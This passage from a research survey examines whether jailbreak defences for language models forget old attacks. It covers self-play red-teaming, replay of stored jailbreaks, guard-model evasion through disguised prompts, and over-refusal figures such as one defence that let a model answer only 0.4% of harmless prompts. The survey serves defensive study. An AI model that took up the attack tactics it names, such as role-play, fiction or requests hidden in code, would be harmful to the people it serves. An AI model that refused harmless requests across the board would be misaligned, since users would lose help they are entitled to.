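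Attack success is also harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but a grader, usually another language model, has to judge whether a response is harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a defence's measured effect depends on how researchers define and detect success. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Under one attack, a hardened model resisted most attempts according to a language-model grader, but a rule-based grader put the attack success rate at 100%. Changing the grader between rounds could therefore be mistaken for forgetting.

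In language models, needless refusal is the counterpart of an image classifier's lost accuracy on unaltered images. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested one published defence that came close to this. With the defence, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.4% of harmless test prompts, down from 92.4%. Needless refusal can also hide forgetting, because if a later round of training makes the model refuse more of everything, old jailbreaks will keep failing even if the model can no longer tell them from harmless prompts.

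### Failed generalization and harmless fine-tuning

A model can be vulnerable to a jailbreak without having forgotten anything. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, which screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. It caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% under three kinds of disguise. LlamaGuard had not been trained on these disguises, so it failed to generalize.

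Models can also lose safety when developers fine-tune them on harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety during fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) traces the loss over a series of tasks to training examples with large gradients. Filtering out these examples made attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 5.6 times lower than with the baseline method. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data resembles Zhou and Hua's switches from PGD to unaltered images. These results show that later training can weaken safety, but they don't show whether learning to resist a second jailbreak weakens resistance to the first.

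To measure that, researchers have to train a model on two jailbreak families in turn and then retest the first.

### Restarting from the original model

Wang, Qin and colleagues came close to this design. Their defender was RR, a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks, and their attacker was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each of their two rounds went as follows:

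1. The attacker studies its failures, proposes new strategies and tries them on the current defender.
2. A grader sorts the attempts, and the successful ones go into a buffer.
3. The attacker trains on its successes.
4. The trainer creates the next defender by training the original RR on the buffered attacks, paired with refusals, and on ordinary helpful conversations.

In step 4, the trainer restarts from the original model instead of the latest defender to reduce forgetting. The published algorithm never empties the buffer, so the second defender appears to train on successful attacks from both rounds. This is closer to joint training on a growing set of attacks than to training in sequential phases.

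The researchers tested every defender on six known attacks. The attack that hides requests in code succeeded 68.5% of the time against RR and never against either later defender. After the second round, the success rate was zero for all six. Retraining on stored attacks can therefore preserve resistance to known jailbreaks, at least over two rounds.

The attacks the attacker invented are a harder test. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful goals for which at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

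| Attacker | Original RR | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after round 1 | 73 | 4 | not reported |
| after round 2 | not reported | 9 | 7 |

The top row is missing the figure that would show forgetting. That figure is probably low, because the second attacker developed from the first and still achieved only 7%. But the attackers favoured different strategies. Role-play and fiction made up about a quarter of successful strategies in the first round and under 5% in the second, so the second attacker may rarely test what the defender learned about role-play and fiction.

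Wang, Qin and colleagues also don't show whether restarting from RR was necessary. Their ablations vary the attacker but don't include a defender that continues from the previous round. They added prompts from XSTest, a test of needless refusal, to the training data, but none of their reported helpfulness tests measures needless refusal.

### Self-play without stored attacks

Liu and colleagues take the opposite approach and use only new attacks. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A grader scores the exchange, and the model immediately trains on it in both roles. The defender loses points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests.

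They describe no replay, so an old jailbreak returns only if the attacker produces it again. The reward encourages this, because an old attack earns reward again once the defender has forgotten how to resist it. In principle, self-play can therefore replay old attacks when they are needed, much as E-AT draws the attack with the higher error more often. This works only if the attacker can still produce the old attack and tries it often enough to learn that it works.

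An attacker that tries many tactics is more likely to reveal when an old one works again. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

The table shows results before and after training. The jailbreak columns give attack success rates (%), and the last column gives the percentage of harmless but jailbreak-like prompts that the model answered.

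| Model | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.5 → 17.8 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.1 → 6.4 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 → 14.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

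Every model became safer but also refused somewhat more harmless prompts. The increase in refusals was largest for the model whose earlier safety training had been undone. Without the method's private reasoning step, the ordinary Llama model answered only 52.8% of these harmless prompts.

Self-play also beat training on a fixed set of attacks. WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% of the time after training on fixed attacks. Both versions had the same extra fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. This is evidence that self-play generalizes better, but it doesn't show whether the final model still resists attacks from early in self-play, because the benchmarks contain other attacks.

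*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also leaves this open. It tests the defender against the attacker from the same training step and finds the defender relatively robust, as one would expect because it was trained against that attacker.

### Does storing attacks help?

The closest published comparison comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*. Their method, SSP, also has one model play both roles, but it keeps a pool of jailbreaks that the defender failed to resist. Each stored jailbreak $i$ has a replay priority of

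$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the defender's latest reward on item $i$, between 0 and 1, $n_i$ is how often the trainer has replayed that item, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The rule favours items on which the defender's latest reward is low and, like CAS, items that the trainer has rarely used.

The researchers trained four models with replay, without replay, and with replay but without the priority rule. The table shows their attack success rates (%), averaged over six outside jailbreak methods.

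| Model | No replay | Replay without the rule | Replay with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Replay helped on every model, and on three of the four the priority rule contributed more than replay itself. But even without replay, average attack success rates were far below the 68% to 81% measured with no defence, so self-play on new attacks accounts for most of the improvement. Replay also adds examples to each update, so part of its benefit may come from more training.

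This comparison doesn't measure forgetting either, because the six test methods are not the attacks the model trained against earlier. The pool also protects poorly against forgetting. The trainer removes a jailbreak once the defender handles it well, so it can't be replayed if later training undoes that progress. A better design might keep these jailbreaks and occasionally retest them.

SSP had refusal rates of 24% to 25% on harmless prompts, lower than the 28% to 36% for four other defences. Without a figure for the undefended models, it's unclear how much needless refusal the training added.

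### Keeping methods or memories

Repeated red-teaming, in which testers look for new weaknesses after each update, can preserve old attacks as training data or as methods to rerun. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) adds newly generated jailbreaks to the data for the defender's later training. In each round, *Safin-1.5* (2026) runs a set of red-teaming methods against the current model and trains on the attacks that succeed. An attack that no longer succeeds drops out of the training data, but its method can stay in the set, and rerunning it can reveal if the model becomes vulnerable again. Rerunning the method corresponds to recomputing an image attack instead of reusing stored images.

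Other defences store what they learn outside the model. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small helper model that looks up the two most similar past attacks before it advises the main model or blocks a prompt. Developers can add new attacks to its memory without further training. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) turn each successful attack into a general written rule without updating the weights. In their tests, the defence did not refuse needlessly more often as the memory grew. Later training cannot overwrite this kind of memory, but the defence may still retrieve the wrong entry or misapply a relevant one.

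### Sequences of jailbreak families

*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) tests a defence that keeps learning during use, on models that accept both images and text. After exposure to one jailbreak type, FigStep, and then another, MM-SafetyBench, the defence still worked well when FigStep attacks resumed, with no sign of catastrophic forgetting.

The defence may have relearned FigStep instead of remembering it. The defence needs only a few examples to learn a jailbreak, and each test uses 500, so the average success rate could stay low even if the first few attempts all worked. Measuring FigStep's success rate when it returns, before the defence updates, would distinguish relearning from remembering.

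Yang and colleagues updated a small prompt-screening model on ten jailbreak families in turn, using about 50 examples of each. The model detected every test prompt from all ten families, or 98% on average when each training phase stopped early. They conclude that it retained what it had learned about earlier families, but they describe testing each family after the update on that family, which measures learning rather than retention. In their main experiments, they reset the model for every family, so forgetting between families cannot occur.

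Their updates also contain only unsafe prompts, which could teach the model to block too much. They check for this with F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of blocked prompts that are truly unsafe. The test set has 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts, so blocking everything would give an F1 of about 80% for the unsafe class. Updating all the weights gave 80.0%, and updating only small added matrices (LoRA) gave 85.2%. The first model may therefore be blocking nearly everything, in which case perfect detection would be little evidence that it remembers earlier attacks.

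In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split 15 jailbreak types into three groups and added one group at each step. The table shows attack success rates (%) on two benchmarks that mix many jailbreaks.

| Model and training | Benchmark | Before | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | WildJailbreak | 40.1 | 33.5 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
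| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | SG-Bench | 36.6 | 28.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | WildJailbreak | 40.1 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | SG-Bench | 36.6 | 25.0 | 5.1 | 1.7 |

Attack success fell at every step, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B. On a mixed benchmark, gains against some attack families can hide a loss of robustness to another, but a very low overall success rate limits how large that loss can be. If a family made up a third of SG-Bench, an overall rate of 2.5% would mean that its attacks succeeded at most 7.5% of the time. The WildJailbreak results could hide much more forgetting.

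Mou and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" to mean a decline in general ability rather than robustness. By the third step, updating all of Llama's weights had cut its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 54.5% to 44.7%, while LoRA left it at 53.7%. The two methods also used different training objectives, so LoRA may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Testing old attackers on new defenders

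Most self-play studies omit a test that saves the attacker and defender at regular intervals and runs every saved attacker against every saved defender. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*, which mainly concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email.

To find out whether the attacker forgets, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of training against every saved defender. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, so the attacker seems to have retained its skill. The same results could also show that the defender forgets, if an early attacker's success rate fell against successive defenders and then rose again. Wallace and colleagues do not analyse the results this way, but they report that early attackers are weak and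 that the defender's robustness to separate test attacks rose fairly steadily during self-play, which makes severe forgetting less likely.

The attackers were also trained against many defenders at once. Attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Keeping old defenders in training may therefore preserve a wider range of attacks, but the experiments do not show whether this helps the newest defender stay robust to them.

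For jailbreaks, a full test would also need the joint-training and later-attack-only controls from the image experiments. Each model should be tested on both stored prompts and new ones from the saved attacker, with the same grader throughout and a separate set of harmless prompts at every stage. The test would need more than the 100 goals that Wang, Qin and colleagues used, because a rise in attack success from 4% to 9% is only about 1.4 standard errors with 100 goals per test, compared with about 4.6 with 1,000.
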